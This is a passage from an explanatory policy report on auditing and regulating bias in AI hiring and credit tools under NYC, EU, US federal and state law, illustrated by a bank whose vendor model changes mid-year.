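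The auditor must use records of real decisions unless there are too few for a statistically significant result, in which case the auditor can use invented test data. The records can come from several employers, even if they were filling different types of job. This allows the kind of pooling that made pymetrics' results look acceptable when individual positions failed. The auditor may not infer anyone's race from a name or address, so a bank that monitors its tool using estimated group membership cannot reuse those figures for the audit.

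Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its own tool falls under the definition. Outsiders usually cannot check that decision.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

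The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more staff, a larger budget and a new research division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. These changes should help the department catch more missing or defective audits, but they would not help with a model that changed after a valid audit.

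### The EU's postponed duties

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool in December 2026 therefore cannot yet rely on the high-risk duties.

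When the duties start, they will cover more of a system's life than Local Law 144 does:

- Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
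- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

The amendments weakened the monitoring requirement only slightly. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that providers still need a monitoring system and a plan, but instead of a binding template, the Commission will publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

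Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system may not be the company that trained the underlying model. If the bank builds its own ranking tool on a general-purpose model, it is both the system's provider and its deployer, and it is hard to see how it could examine training data it has never seen. When a system's developer does not train a model, Article 10 covers only test data, so a bank that only writes prompts may only have to meet the article's requirements for that data.

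Companies that train general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the timetable, under which the article on fines for these companies began to apply a year later. The companies must document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, keep both up to date, and publish the summary of training content. The documentation for the authorities covers methods for detecting bias in the data, where applicable, but the bank has no right to see it. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks. None of these duties requires a company to test how its model ranks the bank's applicants.

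The 2026 regulation removes one obstacle to testing. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, and to other AI systems and models, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. According to the preamble, deployers are included because their actions can also cause bias. A European bank could therefore sometimes measure a gap between groups directly instead of guessing which group each person belongs to.

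### Federal law and the Workday case

US federal law relies mostly on liability after harm occurs. It does not require an employer to get an independent audit before using a hiring model, but rejected applicants can sue.

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring algorithms is also gone. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the new credit rules, described earlier, reflect the same shift. That leaves these claims mainly to private plaintiffs and the states.

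Derek Mobley's suit against Workday tests whether such claims can be brought against a software vendor. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. The court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it the task of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

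In 2025 the court also let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. According to Akin Gump's account of the certification order, the court treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that affected all of them. That could be important for foundation models, because thousands of employers may use one model. It is harder to say whether they use it in the same way, since each employer adds its own instructions. Workday has since argued that the age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The case continues, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

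### State laws that disagree

State law now varies more than federal law. Illinois's House Bill 3773, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and requires them to tell workers and applicants that they use AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since the same day, prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate, and disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The gap in month six could therefore violate the Illinois law by itself, but in Texas it would only be a reason to look for further evidence.

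California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in effect since October 2025, come closest to addressing the fact that audits become outdated. They do not require a bias test, but if someone sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias and how good and recent the testing was. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years. A test from before month four would carry less weight than one from month five, so the bank has a reason to repeat the test.

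Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone much further by requiring companies that use high-risk systems to assess their impact, but the state repealed it before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. The replacement drops impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) mentions a lawsuit by xAI, which could delay it. Colorado therefore imposes no AI-specific duty on the bank in December 2026.

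### Ideological neutrality in federal contracts

US federal agencies must apply a different idea of bias when they buy language models. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts, mainly by asking vendors for documentation and a way for users to report problems.

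Supporters of the order argue that public bodies need accurate answers, and that some developers had distorted the answers their models gave. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. Critics reply that many political questions have no neutral answer, and that singling out one set of ideas is itself a political judgement. They also fear that vendors will abandon useful work against discrimination to protect their contracts.

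The two ideas of bias call for different tests. An auditor of neutrality might ask a model to argue both sides of a tax debate and compare the quality of the answers. A model could pass this test and still rank one group's job applications lower. The standards can also conflict. A provider might narrow a gap in hiring outcomes by training its model to rate one group more favourably, but a federal customer could regard that as a built-in ideological judgement, and a court might regard it as disparate treatment. The order does not bind a private bank's hiring, so it matters in month six only if the deployer is a federal agency, which could then hold the vendor to its contract.

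### A model replaced in month four

The answers for the bank's ranking tool differ considerably:

| Rules | Who had to measure | Who had to notify | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Nobody clearly, until the audit expires in month 12 | The bank tells candidates that it uses a tool, but not that the model has changed | The bank, under other discrimination laws |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | The system's provider, with the deployer watching its operation | The deployer reports a risk to the system's provider and the authorities; the model's provider updates its documentation | The employer, under discrimination law; each company can be fined for its own breaches |
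| US federal law | Nobody had a specific duty to retest | Nobody | The bank, and possibly a vendor acting as its agent |
| Illinois | Nobody, although the bank is liable for discriminatory effects | The bank tells applicants that it uses AI | The bank |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Nobody has to carry out an impact assessment | The bank tells applicants about the tool | The bank, under discrimination law |

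The answer in New York is uncertain because the rules do not define when a changed tool becomes a new one. An applicant's lawyer could argue that nobody has audited the tool containing the new model, so the bank should have stopped using it in month four. The bank would reply that it still uses the same tool, with an audit less than a year old, and the wording of the rules fits that reading at least as well.

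Even the next audit might miss a change that happened partway through the year. Suppose equal numbers of people from groups A and B apply each month, and the tool always selects 50% of group A. It selects 45% of group B through month five and 38% from month six onwards, so the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. An auditor who pools the year's records would get a selection rate of 40.9% for group B and a ratio of 0.82. The published ratio would be above four-fifths, although the monthly ratio had been below four-fifths for seven months.

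The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a new audit when a system changes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance. Providers of hiring and credit systems do this assessment themselves. Replacing the underlying model might not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it from the start, and a bank that does not know about the replacement cannot assess it. The Act requires a written agreement between the system's provider and its suppliers, which could oblige suppliers to announce such a change. An investigator might also have to deal with two supervisors, because the EU's AI Office oversees the model while national authorities generally oversee a deployer from a different corporate group.

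The bank's ignorance could matter more as US law moves from outcomes towards intent. A plaintiff who claims disparate impact does not need to show that the bank knew about the new model, but one who has to prove intent must show that it did, or at least that it learned of the gap and carried on. A bank that never measures the gap would then be safer in court than one that finds it in month six and fixes it in month nine.

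It is also unclear whether the model's provider could be held responsible. The court could see Workday as the employers' agent because its software, as Mobley describes it, sorts applicants for them. A company that sells general access to a model could argue more convincingly that it took over no hiring decisions. The bank could try to recover its losses under the contract, but the public contracts that Facchini examined do not guarantee that a model will stay the same.

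### Audits that a change would trigger

Business groups object mainly to the cost and uncertainty of further duties. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's case against several New York City bills. One bill would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone could market, sell or deploy them. Tomkowitz argues that this could amount to a pre-deployment approval system and could cover widely used, low-risk software. The Chamber prefers risk assessments and documentation for clearly defined high-risk uses, with standards in place before enforcement begins.

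The point about standards is strong, since the EU had to postpone its own duties partly because it lacked them. The objection about cost depends on what counts as a change. If every edit to a prompt required an independent audit, a bank that adjusted its instructions weekly would need 52 audits a year and would probably stop improving them. Changes by the provider are much rarer. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months, or roughly one per endpoint every two years. Smaller shifts and announced replacements would add to this, but the number is manageable.

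The bank could also keep the cost down by testing in stages. After any notice or suspected change, it would rerun a fixed set of paired applications, which it could do without an outside auditor. It would commission a full audit only if the results changed by more than an agreed margin or the provider had replaced the model outright. The bank would still have to compare real applicants' selection rates before and after the change, rather than for the year as a whole.

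Confidentiality justifies withholding training data or parameters from an auditor more than it justifies refusing this kind of test. The bank already has the applications, the outputs and its own decisions, so it needs only the date of the change and an accurate version name from the provider. These reveal very little about how the model works. A provider might reasonably delay releasing the details of an urgent security fix, but it could still say that something had changed.

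Publication is a more difficult problem, because a duty to publish can discourage testing beyond the legal minimum. DLA Piper, for example, suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings from people who sue, and for an employer that is sensible advice. One compromise would be to require publication of the full audit but let the bank keep the results of a quick replay private for a short period while it fixes a problem. The law would have to set that period, because applicants go on losing jobs in the meantime.
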